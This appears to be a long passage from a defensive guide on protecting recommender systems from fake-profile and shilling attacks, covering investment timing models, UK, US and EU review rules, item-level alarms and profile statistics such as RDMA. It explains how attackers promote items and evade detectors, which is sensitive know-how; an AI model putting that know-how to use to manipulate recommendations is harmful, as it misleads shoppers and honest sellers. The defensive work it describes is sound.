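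However, researchers have studied attacks since at least 2004, when Lam and Riedl published their experiments. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey of the field, lists conference tutorials on the subject in 2020 and 2023 and describes robustness as a focus of recent research. An engineer who wants to learn about fake profiles can easily do so.

One problem is that robustness and accuracy are often treated as separate subjects. Merra told Recsperts that some researchers had adopted adversarial training, a method designed to make models withstand small disturbances, because it raised their accuracy scores, without asking where the gain came from. His own work showed that the method could make a recommender favour popular items even more. A team can check whether it also separates the two subjects by reading the report on the last model it released. If the report compares accuracy and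 speed but includes no test with added fake profiles, the team has repeated the usual academic comparison, which leaves out robustness.

### The case for some delay

Many platforms did protect themselves, at least partly. When researchers studied these sites, eBay gave extra weight to registered users, Amazon relied on purchases and Yelp filtered reviews. The researchers did not report when each company introduced these controls, so they may have come before serious attacks or in response to them. The host of Recsperts assumed that Netflix has defences, which is reasonable, but outsiders can seldom do more than guess.

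Company secrecy makes it hard to tell how often protection is planned too late. Companies have little reason to announce that fake profiles fooled them, so late protection may be more common than it looks. But they also keep quiet about controls that work, so researchers and journalists write mostly about the failures they can find, which could make late protection look more common than it is.

Waiting can make sense too. A new site with few visitors offers attackers little, and its operator doesn't yet know which kind of attack to expect. Most security incidents of other kinds are cheap. DSIT and the Home Office found that British businesses put the median cost of their most disruptive breach or attack in the past year at £0, although the costliest 5% of cases came to £4,000 or more. Most of those incidents were phishing, so the amounts don't show what an attack on a recommender would cost,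 but they help explain why a small company might decide to deal with attacks only when they happen.

Early protection can also do harm. If a defence favours popular items because their many genuine ratings make them hard to manipulate, new products, which a young marketplace depends on, will be harder to find. As Merra pointed out, encouraging genuine users to rate and buy more improves both accuracy and security, so some work on growth also protects the site. But a young site doesn't have that activity yet, so its operator can't rely on growth alone.

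The evidence makes it plausible that operators protect recommenders late, but it does not show that they do so too late. Many organisations that used machine learning had no specific protection for it in 2020, and a substantial minority still had no process for checking their AI tools in 2026. Showing that protection came too late would require knowing when attacks on a platform became profitable, when the operator began to defend it, and whether the losses in between exceeded the cost of earlier protection. No published study reports all of this for even one platform. An operator can find some of it in its own records, starting with when the oldest account it later closed as fake was opened and when anyone first looked for such accounts.

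## Deciding when to start, and what to do first

An operator who builds protection too early may pay for defences against attacks that never come, but if the operator waits too long, the model may already have learned from fake profiles. Economists have studied the same choice in ordinary computer security for more than twenty years, and two of their models show that waiting can be rational. Both assume that a defender who waits will see the attacks, but the operator of a recommender often can't see them.

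### How waiting can save money

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn made the argument in 2003 with an invented company, and Gordon, Loeb and colleagues returned to the example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). They treat protection as a real option, an opportunity to invest that a company may take now, later or never.

The company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a nonrefundable $1 million. It considers it equally likely that they would prevent losses of $40,000 a month or $200,000 a month. After one month it will know which figure is right, and it will still be able to hire them at the same price.

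- If the company hires them now, it can expect to save an average of $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year. After the fee, that leaves $440,000.
- If it waits and the losses turn out to be small, it hires nobody, because eleven months at $40,000 would not cover the fee.
- If it waits and the losses turn out to be large, it hires the consultants and gains 11 × $200,000 − $1,000,000 = $1.2 million. The chance of this is one half, so waiting is worth $600,000.

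Waiting is therefore worth $160,000 more than acting at once, even though the company may suffer a month of heavy losses. Waiting lets the company avoid a contract it might not need, and this benefit grows when the losses are more uncertain or the money is harder to get back.

Companies do seem to behave this way. Gordon and colleagues found that four companies sharply increased their security spending immediately after major breaches. After discovering its breach in December 2013, the retailer Target brought forward a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards and card readers. These cases can't show that waiting was wise, because the researchers chose only companies whose defences had failed.

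### Letting attackers reveal the weak points

Böhme and Moore (2010) came to a similar conclusion with their "iterated weakest link" model, first published in 2009. In the model, a system faces 25 possible attacks, each with its own defence. In every round, the defender decides which defences to add. The attacker then picks the cheapest attack still open and carries it out only if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, while the defender has only estimates. After an attack, the defender knows the weak point and can close it in the next round.

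The table shows the defender's best strategy as the estimates become less reliable.

| Uncertainty about the cost of attacks | Defences to build if there is only one chance | Defences to build at the start if more can follow | Rounds with an attack if more can follow | Return on security spending if more can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
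| 4 | 0 | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

When uncertainty is slight, a defender who can add more later should build nine defences instead of twelve and accept a few more attacks. The return on security spending is 52.8%, compared with 31.2% for a defender who has only one chance to build. When uncertainty is great, a defender with one chance does best to build no defences, because the money would probably go to the wrong places. A defender who can respond later still builds a few, then uses the attacks to decide where to put the rest.

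Böhme and Moore use British payment cards as an example. When banks began to require PINs, fraud in shops fell, and fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the card present. The banks had not expected them to adapt so quickly. Many banks later introduced card readers that check the PIN for online transactions too.

An operator can apply this to the list of threats to a recommender. Many of them may never affect a particular site, so building a specialised defence against each one before launch would waste money. In the model, however, building more in advance is worthwhile when defences have high initial costs and uncertainty is moderate.

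### Why a recommender is a worse place to wait

An operator can wait for months without learning much about fake profiles. Banks learn about card fraud partly from customers who find strange payments on their statements, but someone who sees a poor product in a list of recommendations has no similar record to check and will probably blame the recommender rather than fake profiles.

In the consultants example, suppose the company notices heavy losses only some of the time, and hires nobody after a month in which it noticed none. Waiting is then worth $600,000 multiplied by the chance of noticing. If that chance is 50%, waiting is worth $300,000, compared with $440,000 for acting at once. Waiting is better only if the company would notice heavy losses more than about 73% of the time. An operator who doesn't monitor individual items has little reason to expect to notice losses that often.

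In both models, the damage also stops when a new defence starts. A real recommender, however, keeps learning from old fake profiles after the operator has blocked new ones. In the same example, suppose that a month of heavy losses leaves behind false data that the company must pay to remove. If the clean-up costs more than $320,000, waiting is the worse choice even for a company that notices every attack.

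In both models, the defender can also act quickly. The consultants start as soon as the company hires them, and each new defence is ready for the next round. In practice, an operator may need months to build a system that finds coordinated groups of accounts, and meanwhile a growing site becomes more attractive to attackers.

*Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulated organisations that invest only when the number, severity or cost of incidents reaches a set level. These organisations were slow to build the ability to respond, and their managers got trapped in a cycle that hid the risk from them. The same could happen to a recommender's operator, who finds very few fake profiles because nobody is paid to look for them, and then takes the low number as a reason not to pay anyone.

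Neither model includes every benefit of early protection. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, though they acknowledge that weak security can also harm others, such as a shop's customers and honest sellers. Chronopoulos (2018), in *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, notes that security may also give a company an advantage over its rivals.

### Learning without waiting for an attack

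An operator can sometimes get the information sooner. Gordon and colleagues extended their example to a company in a group whose members tell one another about attacks. Suppose the group's reports predict with 85% accuracy whether the losses will be large. The company hires the consultants at once if the reports predict large losses, and otherwise waits a month. This strategy is worth $646,000, which is $46,000 more than always waiting. It is better than always waiting as long as the reports are more than about 72% accurate.

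Reports are likely to be most accurate when they come from similar companies. A marketplace for second-hand clothes would learn more from another clothes marketplace than from a video service, though the two clothes marketplaces may compete and be reluctant to help each other. A group that shares reports is also less useful when some members take information without giving any. Gordon and colleagues did not test any of this on real companies.

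A simulated attack can also reduce the uncertainty before launch. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to security work that developers do before they release software. In the extended model, the defender learns more about the weak points from this work, which also makes attacks more expensive. A simulation on a copy of a recommender's data reveals weak points by showing which kinds of fake profile would change the recommendation lists, but it can't show whether anyone intends to create them.

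Operators therefore have the most reason to wait before building expensive defences against a particular attack, and the least reason to delay keeping records that would reveal an attack, because without records they learn nothing by waiting.

### A rule for the starting date

A growing site needs a date by which the more expensive defences must be ready. The following rule gives one:

**Protection must be working before the break-even time falls below the time to undo.**

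The rule is a proposal based on the earlier point that an attack makes a profit only if it lasts longer than its break-even time, which shrinks as growth brings more impressions. None of the economic models above contains the rule, and nobody has tested it on a real platform.

latest start = date when break-even time equals time to undo − time needed to build the protection

Take the invented site on which each fake account must make a purchase. An attack there takes 67 days to break even at launch. Suppose that traffic grows tenfold in the first year, at a steady rate of about 21% a month, and that the operator needs 30 days to undo an attack. After t months:

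break-even time = 67 ÷ 10^(t ÷ 12)

The break-even time for an attack falls to 38 days three months after launch and to 30 days after about 4.2 months, when traffic has reached 2.2 times its original level. Attacks become profitable at that point, so if the protection takes six months to build, work must start 1.8 months before launch. If an operator started on launch day, attacks would be profitable for nearly two months before the protection was finished, and by then an attack would need only 21 days to break even.

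The date is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change | When attacks become profitable | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 months after launch | 1.8 months before launch |
| Undoing an attack takes 14 days | 8.2 months after launch | 2.2 months after launch |
| Undoing an attack takes 53 days | 1.2 months after launch | 4.8 months before launch |
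| Traffic triples in a year | 8.8 months after launch | 2.8 months after launch |
| Traffic still grows tenfold, but by the same amount each month | 1.6 months after launch | 4.4 months before launch |
| Accounts need no purchase, so break-even starts at 13 days | At launch | 6 months before launch |

The 53-day figure comes from He and colleagues' study of Amazon, where half of the deleted reviews had been up for longer than that. A new site that assumes it can undo an attack in 30 days therefore expects to be quicker than Amazon was. The operator can time the clean-up by rehearsing it on a copy of the data, but the time to undo an attack also includes the time it takes to notice it, which could be months on an unmonitored site.

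Cutting the time it takes to undo an attack from 30 days to 14 postpones the deadline by four months. A small team may therefore do better to start with faster detection and repair than with a complicated filter. But if the site drops its purchase requirement for sign-up to attract more users, the deadline comes earlier, because attacks are profitable from the first day.

### What the rule can get wrong

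The example assumes that the number of fake accounts an attacker needs stays the same as the site grows. If the number instead grows in proportion to the number of genuine users, the attacker's cost grows as fast as the gain. The break-even time then stays at 67 days, so attacks never become profitable for an attacker who faces a 30-day clean-up. The actual requirement may fall between these two cases. If ten times the traffic requires only about three times as many fake accounts, attacks become profitable after 8.4 months. An operator can investigate this by simulating attacks on samples of different sizes and comparing how many fake profiles each attack needs.

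Basing the calculation on an average seller also gives a date that is too late. At launch, an attack would break even after 22 days if the seller's margin were $30 a sale instead of $10. The operator should therefore calculate the date for the product whose seller has the most to gain. If the inputs are mostly guesses, it is safer to calculate an early and a late date and plan for the early one.

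Even a correct calculation doesn't account for every attacker. A seller who overestimates the benefit of an attack may lose money on it and still harm customers. The rule also doesn't account for the extortionists, people with grudges and political campaigns described earlier. A site that expects them needs basic protection at launch, even if the rule allows it to wait, and a news or video service should include election dates in its plan.

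### What to build at each stage

The rule gives a deadline for the expensive work. The cheaper work can start earlier, in stages.

| Stage | What should be working | Signs that the stage has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Event logs, saved model versions, removable data and a cost for new accounts | The site is about to collect data that the model will learn from |
| First signs of value | Alarms for individual items, and a simulated attack | Sellers ask how the ranking works, or complain that a rival has risen suddenly |
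| At scale | Detection of coordinated groups, training that resists fake profiles, and a response team | Someone offers fake engagement for the site for sale, or staff confirm that a group of accounts worked together |

The work before launch is mostly deciding what data to keep. An event log records each action with its time, the account or session, the item and the page it came from. It should also show whether the server checked that the action happened. Nobody can recreate these details a year later, when an odd pattern makes them important. The operator should consider data-protection law when deciding how long to keep them.

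Saved model versions let the operator return to a model from before an attack and compare its recommendation lists with the current ones. Every training record also has to stay linked to the account or session that produced it, so that an engineer can remove one group of accounts and retrain. Without that link, the operator may have to discard all data from the affected weeks, including genuine behaviour.

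A site can make attackers spend time as well as money on new accounts by having each account wait before its actions affect other people's recommendations. Honest newcomers can still use the site while they wait, so this should put off fewer of them than a stricter sign-up page would.

Questions from sellers about how the ranking works show that they think a higher position is worth money, even though most who ask are probably honest and want to write better product descriptions. An operator can ask the support team to count such questions each month. The number of sales that begin with a recommendation is another sign, and it can also replace guesses in the break-even calculation. This is a good time to repeat any simulation from before launch, because it will have used borrowed or invented data.

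An advertisement for fake clicks or reviews on the site is stronger evidence, because the seller expects to find customers. The advertisement may be a swindle, and the clicks may not work, but staff can check for such advertisements for free. They can search for the site's name once a month on the marketplaces and social networks where these sellers advertise. They can also check whether vendors of phone verification have listed the site.

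Unlike a count of known attacks, these outside signs don't depend on the operator's own ability to detect fake profiles, so they can break the cycle in which a company sees no attacks because it isn't looking. However, they may come late. If group detection takes six months to build, an operator who starts when the first advertisement appears will be without it for those six months. Such a sign is a reason to bring a planned start date forward, but not seeing one doesn't justify a delay.

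On a medium-sized site, the response team might be one engineer who works on ranking and one person who handles abuse, with the authority to stop recommending an item while they investigate. Somebody should recalculate the deadline every few months, and whenever the site changes how people sign up or which actions the model learns from.

### Legal duties that set their own dates

The law can require protection before the break-even calculation justifies it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, in effect since October 21, 2024, bans businesses from writing, selling or buying fake reviews. Ratings without any words count as reviews, according to the text attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025). The rule also bans selling or buying fake followers, views, likes and similar signs of social media influence that can mislead people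 for a commercial purpose, if the seller or buyer knew or should have known they were fake. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

The rule places much lighter duties on a platform that only hosts other people's reviews. FTC staff, answering questions from businesses, say that a retailer is not liable under the rule for fake reviews on its site if it did not write or buy them. The rule also doesn't require the retailer to investigate whether reviews are genuine. The rule therefore sets no date by which such a platform's protection must work. The staff add that their answers are not definitive, and other consumer laws may still apply.

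A young site can easily do things the exemption doesn't cover. The exemption is for merely hosting reviews, so it doesn't protect a founder who fills empty product pages with invented ones. It also doesn't cover reviews that a business features in its marketing, so a promotional email that quotes a customer's praise would probably need more care than the product page it came from. A site that claims to show all or most of its reviews may withhold those it reasonably believes are fake, but it must apply the same test to positive and negative reviews.

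Hosts have to do more under British law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fake ones. Its consumer rules came into force on April 6, 2025, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews* (2026). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the rules, gave businesses three months to adapt. A new site with British users has this duty from the first review it publishes, even if an attack would be unprofitable.

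The CMA then looked at the websites of more than 100 businesses. City AM's *Just Eat and Autotrader face fake reviews investigation* reports that more than half might be breaking the rules because their policies against fake reviews were inadequate, and that the CMA decided to write to 54 of them. A written policy is therefore one of the first things a site needs, and it costs far less than a detection system.

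In March 2026, the CMA opened its first formal cases about fake reviews under the Act, as TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* explains. LBC's *Just Eat and Autotrader among five firms under investigation over online reviews* describes what the CMA is investigating:

- whether the rating system of Just Eat, a food delivery service, inflated the stars of some restaurants and grocers
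- whether some one-star reviews of the car marketplace Autotrader, which the review company Feefo moderated, stayed hidden and did not count towards its ratings
- whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews
- whether Pasta Evangelists, a fresh pasta company, offered customers discounts for five-star reviews without disclosing it.

The CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced the cases. If it finds that a company broke the law, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 10% of global turnover. By mid-October 2026, the CMA had opened 20 investigations of all kinds under its new consumer powers. It had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026).

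None of the five review cases involves suspected manipulation of a recommender by outsiders, but the Just Eat case is relevant to recommender operators because it concerns how a platform calculates its own ratings. An earlier CMA case is closer to the problem of fake profiles. In June 2025, under the previous law, Amazon agreed to maintain "robust processes" to detect and remove fake reviews quickly, and to punish sellers who use them. A regulator may therefore care about how quickly a site undoes manipulation, as well as whether it has a policy.

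The American and British review rules are little help with attacks that use only clicks or joint visits. Attackers could manipulate the related-item lists of a shop that has no reviews or ratings, and neither set of rules would have given the shop a deadline to prepare.

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with recommenders more directly, but its strictest duties apply only to the largest services. Articles 34 and 35 cover online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These services must assess serious risks to society, including risks to consumer protection and elections, at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

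Article 34 requires the assessment to consider the design of the recommender and deliberate manipulation of the service, including through fake accounts and automated use. Article 35 requires the service to take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. These measures may include testing and changing the recommender. A platform that has simulated attacks on its own data will already have some of the evidence for the assessment.

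The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a service of its designation. Platforms have to publish their EU user numbers every six months, so they can usually tell when they are approaching the threshold. A platform that needs six months to build protection and starts only when the notice arrives will be two months late.

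## Monitoring items and recommendations for signs of attack

In the earlier example, an attack with cheap accounts breaks even after 13 days. An operator who notices it on day four therefore has nine days to remove its effect before the attacker profits. Noticing it that early requires good records, a daily check of individual items and someone to investigate the alarms.

### What to record from the first day

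The event log that a site needs before launch can be fairly short, but someone will probably need each field below to investigate an attack.

| What to record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| The time of each action, on the server's own clock | Shows bursts, and actions that follow one another too quickly for a person |
| The date the account opened and the date it passed each check | Shows how much of an item's activity came from new or unverified accounts |
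| How the user reached the item: a recommendation, a search or a link from another site | Helps to separate readers of a news story from people who received a link and a payment |
| Codes for the device and payment method | Link accounts that one person may control |
| The lists that users saw, or a random sample of them | Show how often each item appeared, even if nobody clicked on it |
| Returns, complaints and early exits, such as leaving a video within seconds | Show whether people who followed a recommendation were glad they did |
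| The data that trained each version of the model | Shows which versions learned from a fake account and which lists they affected |

Dates are more useful than labels that change. If a database records only that an account is "verified", nobody can tell whether the account was verified before or after it rated the target item.

The device and payment fields need the most care because they are personal data in many countries. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an operator needs a legal basis for collecting them, a clear purpose and a limit on how long to keep them. A scrambled code that is always the same for the same card is enough to link two accounts, so the log can leave out the card number.

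Links between accounts are useful but can mislead. In announcing its 2025 Trust & Safety Report, Yelp said it had placed 363 alerts on business pages that year because of suspicious reviews. Some of these pages had received many suspicious positive reviews from a single IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Others had reviews from users who might belong to a group that trades reviews. But a family, an office or a university can share one connection, so a shared address is a reason to investigate further but does not prove fraud.

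### Signs to look for in each item

Attackers can disguise a fake profile in many ways. *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2015) points out that every attack still has to change the target item's ratings, usually within a short time because a long attack costs more. An operator can therefore find some attacks by monitoring items, without judging individual accounts or knowing which type of fake profile the attacker used.

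The simplest sign of an attack is a burst of ratings, clicks or views. Yu and colleagues observe that the groups who fake clicks on Taobao have to make many in a short time. A burst is easy to measure, but it has many innocent causes, so it is more convincing alongside another sign.

A rising share of activity from new accounts can reveal an attack too slow to cause a burst. Suppose an item gets 300 genuine ratings a month, 30 of them from accounts less than a month old. An attacker adds two ratings a day from new accounts. After a month, new accounts have supplied 90 of 360 ratings, or 25% instead of the usual 10%. An attacker can avoid raising this share by opening accounts early and leaving them unused, but then has to pay for them long before the attack earns anything.

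To look for attacks on related-item lists, the operator can save each day's lists and check for obscure items that have just appeared beside bestsellers. The Taobao fraud described by Li and colleagues depends on such links between a poor product and popular ones. The operator can then check who created the link. If 35 of the 40 sessions that connect a phone case to a popular coffee machine came from accounts opened that week, the operator should investigate. *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) automates a similar search. It builds a graph of items that the same users visited or rated together, looks for suspicious items in it, and examines whether the suspicious ratings were close together in time.

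A few shared visits can also link two items by chance. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, by Feng, Yang and colleagues, describes this as a particular difficulty with low-cost attacks, whose few fake profiles are hard to distinguish from accidental overlap. Ignoring links based on very few shared visits reduces false alarms, but it also makes small attacks easier to miss.

The last sign is an item that gains recommendations while its returns, complaints or early exits rise. An attacker can fake clicks on a poor product, but can't easily make genuine customers like it. The operator should calculate the return rate only for people who arrived through a recommendation, because paid reviewers are likely to keep the goods and would lower the overall rate. This sign comes late, since customers may take weeks to return something, and it can point to a faulty batch or a misleading photograph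 instead of an attack. In those cases the operator should probably recommend the item less anyway, so the check is worthwhile even if there is no attack.

### An alarm that adds up small excesses

A daily limit on ratings has an obvious weakness. If the limit is high enough to allow for ordinary busy days, an attacker can stay just below it for weeks. A cumulative sum deals with this by carrying each day's excess over to the next:

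today's sum = yesterday's sum + today's ratings − 13, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose an item normally gets 10 ratings a day and the alarm goes off when the sum rises above 15 (these numbers are also invented). The allowance of 13 leaves room for slightly busy days. On an ordinary day, the sum falls by 3 or stays at zero.

An attacker who adds eight fake ratings a day brings the daily total to about 18, which is 5 over the allowance. The sum reaches 5, 10, 15 and then 20, so the alarm goes off on day four on average. An attacker who adds only two a day brings the total to 12, which is below the allowance, so the sum doesn't build up even though 60 fake ratings arrive every month.

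The operator can make the alarm more sensitive, but it then goes off more often by chance. The table shows approximate results for a site with a million such items, if genuine ratings arrive independently at an average of 10 a day.

| Daily allowance | Alarm goes off above | Time to catch eight fakes a day | Time to catch two fakes a day | False alarms a day, per million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
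| 13 | 15 | 4 days | 4 months, mostly by luck | 75 |
| 13 | 10 | 3 days | 6 weeks, mostly by luck | 950 |
| 11 | 15 | 3 days | 2 weeks | 5,500 |

Lowering the alarm level from 15 to 10 catches the larger attack a day sooner but causes about twelve times as many false alarms. The last setting catches the slow attack within two weeks, but if each alarm takes five minutes to check, its 5,500 alarms would need nearly 60 people working full time, compared with one person for the first setting. Most sites can find slow attacks better by using new neighbours, the share of activity from new accounts, and the comparison run described below.

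Real ratings are less regular than this calculation assumes. They rise at weekends and when one customer's post sends friends to the same page, so a real site would have more false alarms than the table suggests. Some items also get one rating a month while others get thousands a day. Eight fake ratings would stand out on the first kind but not the second, so each item needs an allowance based on its own history.

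If there are too many alarms to check, the operator can start with the items that have gained the most recommendations, because an attack on those items would do the most harm.

### What tests on film ratings found

Researchers have tested more elaborate alarms that use the values of incoming ratings as well as their number. Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2006) split each item's ratings, in order of arrival, into groups of equal size and calculated each group's average and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread, so it falls when nearly everyone gives a 5. The best group size depends on the number of fake profiles, which an operator doesn't know, so they also designed a method that adjusts the size as it runs.

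*Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) compares ratings across periods of time and allows for different kinds of item. A fad attracts a burst of ratings and then fades, while a classic may get a steady number for years. The same burst is therefore less suspicious on a new release than on an old film. However, items change type as they age, so an operator would have to keep reclassifying them.

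The 2015 method avoids fixed periods. It looks at the gaps between one rating and the next, and divides the history where closely spaced ratings give way to widely spaced ones. It then uses a chi-square test to check whether the mix of ratings in each period is unusual:

χ² = Σ (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

In an invented example, an item has 300 ratings, 90 of them fives. A new period brings 30 more, 18 of them fives. If both periods had the same mix, the new one should contain about 10 fives. A chi-squared test comparing fives with other ratings across the two periods gives a χ² of about 11.1. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the new period is suspicious.

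Gao and colleagues tested this on MovieLens films with at least 20 ratings. When the fake profiles amounted to 1% of users, the method found nearly 80% of promotion attacks and over 85% of demotion attacks. At 3% or more, it found over 90% of both. The type of fake profile made little difference. Films with few ratings were harder to protect. In a test that included them, with five fake ratings per target, the method found fewer than 45% of promotion attacks.

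The method also wrongly marked 5.6% to 6% of normal periods as suspicious. If each of a million items had one new normal period a month, that rate would produce at least 56,000 false alarms a month, or about 1,900 a day. Dividing the histories into fewer periods reduced the rate to about 4%, but the method then found fewer than 40% of the promotion attacks at the 1% level. On 618 films with at least 500 ratings each, the method wrongly marked about 10% of normal periods, compared with less than 4% for the two older methods. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals*, a 2019 study of a related method, also concluded that the false alarm rate still needed to come down.

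False alarms were most common with segment profiles, reaching about 9% in the largest attacks. This is probably because these profiles give their filler items the lowest rating, so those items look like targets too. A suspicious item may therefore be only a filler item, as the café in Halifax may have been.

Imperfect item alarms can still narrow down which accounts to examine. *Shilling attack detection for recommender systems based on credibility of group users* first finds suspicious periods, then examines only the accounts that were active in them. This takes much less work than examining every account on the site.

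All of these methods work best against attackers who are in a hurry. Gao and colleagues also added the fake ratings themselves, so they knew which ratings were fake. *Attacks and detections in recommender systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that existing defences rarely deal with real data in which the attacks are unlabelled. An operator can test an alarm more realistically by running it on the site's own past data, with and without simulated attacks.

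### The comparison run

The signs so far come mostly from activity around an item. An operator can also measure how far suspicious accounts are changing the recommendations, by retraining the model without them:

1. Train the recommender on the usual data and save the lists for a fixed group of established users.
2. Remove all activity from accounts that are less than 30 days old or have not passed the site's checks. Retrain, and save the lists for the same users.
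3. Put that activity back, remove the same amount at random from established accounts, and retrain again.
4. Inspect the items that lose far more places in step 2 than in step 3.

The third step is there because removing any data will move some items. The table gives an invented example. Each percentage is the share of users with the item on their list.

| Item | All data | Without new and unverified accounts | Without random activity |
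|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife, on sale for two years | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Popular novel | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Toy released last week | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The knife is the most suspicious because it has been on sale for two years, yet almost all of its recommendations depend on new or unverified accounts. The toy's recommendations also fall sharply without those accounts, but it has had no time to attract customers with older accounts, and many people may have joined the site to buy it. It would be fairer to compare the toy with others released in the same week.

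Because this run measures the total effect, it can reveal a slow attack that never made any single day look unusual. It can also reveal an attack on an item's neighbours, which leaves few traces on the target itself. Recommendations vary between training runs, so the operator should repeat each step a few times, as in the earlier simulations. On a site that counts joint visits, recalculating the lists takes fairly little computing power. With a large neural model, the operator may only have enough computing power to run the comparison once a week, or on a smaller model that may react differently.

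The comparison misses attackers who use old accounts, pay genuine customers or force visits through other people's browsers. The operator can look for some of these by leaving out a different group, such as visits that began on other websites. On a very young site, almost all accounts are new, so removing them would leave too little to train on. Until it has more history, the site can instead leave out just the unverified accounts. The procedure is a reasonable extension of the simulations, but nobody appears to have published a test of how many real attacks it finds.

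### Press coverage, sales, holidays and fans

Most unusual activity may have nothing to do with a paid attack. In 2025, Yelp placed more than 1,450 alerts on the pages of American businesses that received a flood of reviews after gaining public attention. This was 58% more than in 2024 and about four times the number of alerts for suspicious reviews worldwide. Viral social media posts caused 75% of the incidents, up from 60% the year before. Yelp removed more than 80,000 reviews in connection with the alerts, or about 55 per alert.

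An investigator can usually tell the common causes apart by checking when the activity started, where the users came from and what else they did.

| Cause | What it usually looks like | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | A sudden rise from old and new accounts, then a decline over several days | Visits from news sites and searches for the item's name |
| A sale | A rise that starts with a price cut | The price history, and whether other discounted items rose too |
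| A holiday | A rise across a whole category | The same weeks in earlier years |
| Organised fans | Many actions within hours of a release, some from new accounts | Whether the accounts also use related items and return later |
| Paid activity | A rise in one item with no public cause, or links to unrelated popular items | Account dates, shared devices and the comparison run |

Subtracting the whole category's growth in ratings removes much of the effect of holidays and sitewide sales. If all toys get four times their usual number of ratings in December, a toy that gets five times its usual number is only slightly unusual.

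An innocent explanation doesn't rule out an attack. Sellers may cut prices while they are buying reviews, as many did on Amazon, so a burst during a sale may be partly genuine and partly paid. The investigator should still check who the users were.

Language is another useful way to divide the data. In 2025, Valve began showing separate review scores for different languages on its game store, Steam, partly because some games have translation problems, as GamingOnLinux's *Valve announce language specific user review scores for Steam games* (2025) explains. A poor translation could cause a wave of bad reviews in one language that looks like a coordinated demotion attack.

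PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* reports that Valve's automated tool checks every game on Steam for unusual review activity in close to real time and alerts a team, which investigates the cause. Before introducing the system, the team ran the tool over Steam's past reviews and investigated the causes of the unusual activity it found, according to The Nerd Stash. An operator can copy this step to learn how many alarms to expect and which causes are common on their site.

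Valve acted on 44 review-bombing incidents on Steam from March to the end of 2019, or about one a week, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020). These were protests by players, which need a different response from paid promotion. The article links only one of the incidents to public reports and does not establish whether small developers got as much help as large ones. Monitoring every item automatically should reduce the risk of unequal help, since it doesn't depend on who complains loudest, but people still choose which alarms to act on.

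Yelp's and Valve's figures don't include the number of false alarms or missed attacks. *Online E-Commerce Fraud*, a study of Taobao, reports 98.16% accuracy for a system running on the live site, but accuracy means little when fraud is rare. If 1% of cases were fraudulent, a system that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. The study's results on two large datasets are more informative. At least 97% of the cases the system marked as fraud were fraud, and it found at least 97% of the fraud in the data. These figures still count only fraud that somebody had already identified. An operator can get some idea of what an alarm misses by checking a small random sample of items that did not set it off.

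## Detecting fake profiles and coordinated groups

When an alarm goes off for an item, the operator still has to find out which accounts caused it. Some may belong to genuine users who happened to rate or click on the item that week. A detector can examine each profile on its own, compare profiles with one another, or look for groups of accounts that act on the same items. Attackers can partly evade all three methods, but doing so often takes more resources.

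### Statistics for a single profile

A fake profile usually gives its target an extreme rating, and the target is often an obscure item with few ratings. Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir used this in 2005 in a measure called rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA):

RDMA = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (|rating − item's mean| ÷ number of ratings of that item)

The sum runs over all N items in the profile. A rating that differs from the average raises the score, and the effect is largest for items that few people have rated. The table shows the calculation for a real and a fake profile with four ratings each, using invented numbers. The means and counts are from before the attack.

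| Film | Mean | Number of ratings | Real user's rating | Adds to the sum | Fake profile's rating | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit A | 4.2 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.0008 | 4 | 0.0002 |
| Hit B | 3.6 | 500 | 3 | 0.0012 | 4 | 0.0008 |
| Film C | 3.5 | 200 | 4 | 0.0025 | 3 | 0.0025 |
| Obscure film D | 3.0 | 20 | 4 | 0.0500 | none | none |
| Target | 2.5 | 5 | none | none | 5 | 0.5000 |

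The real user's sum is 0.0545, which gives an RDMA of 0.0545 ÷ 4 = 0.014. The fake profile's RDMA is 0.5035 ÷ 4 = 0.126, about nine times as high, and almost all of it comes from the target item.

This advantage is easy to lose. If the fake profile also rated 36 well-known films, each adding 0.001, its RDMA would fall to 0.5395 ÷ 40 = 0.013, slightly below the real user's. A target with thousands of ratings would hardly affect the score. A real user who loves an obscure film that five other people disliked gets the same high score as the fake profile.

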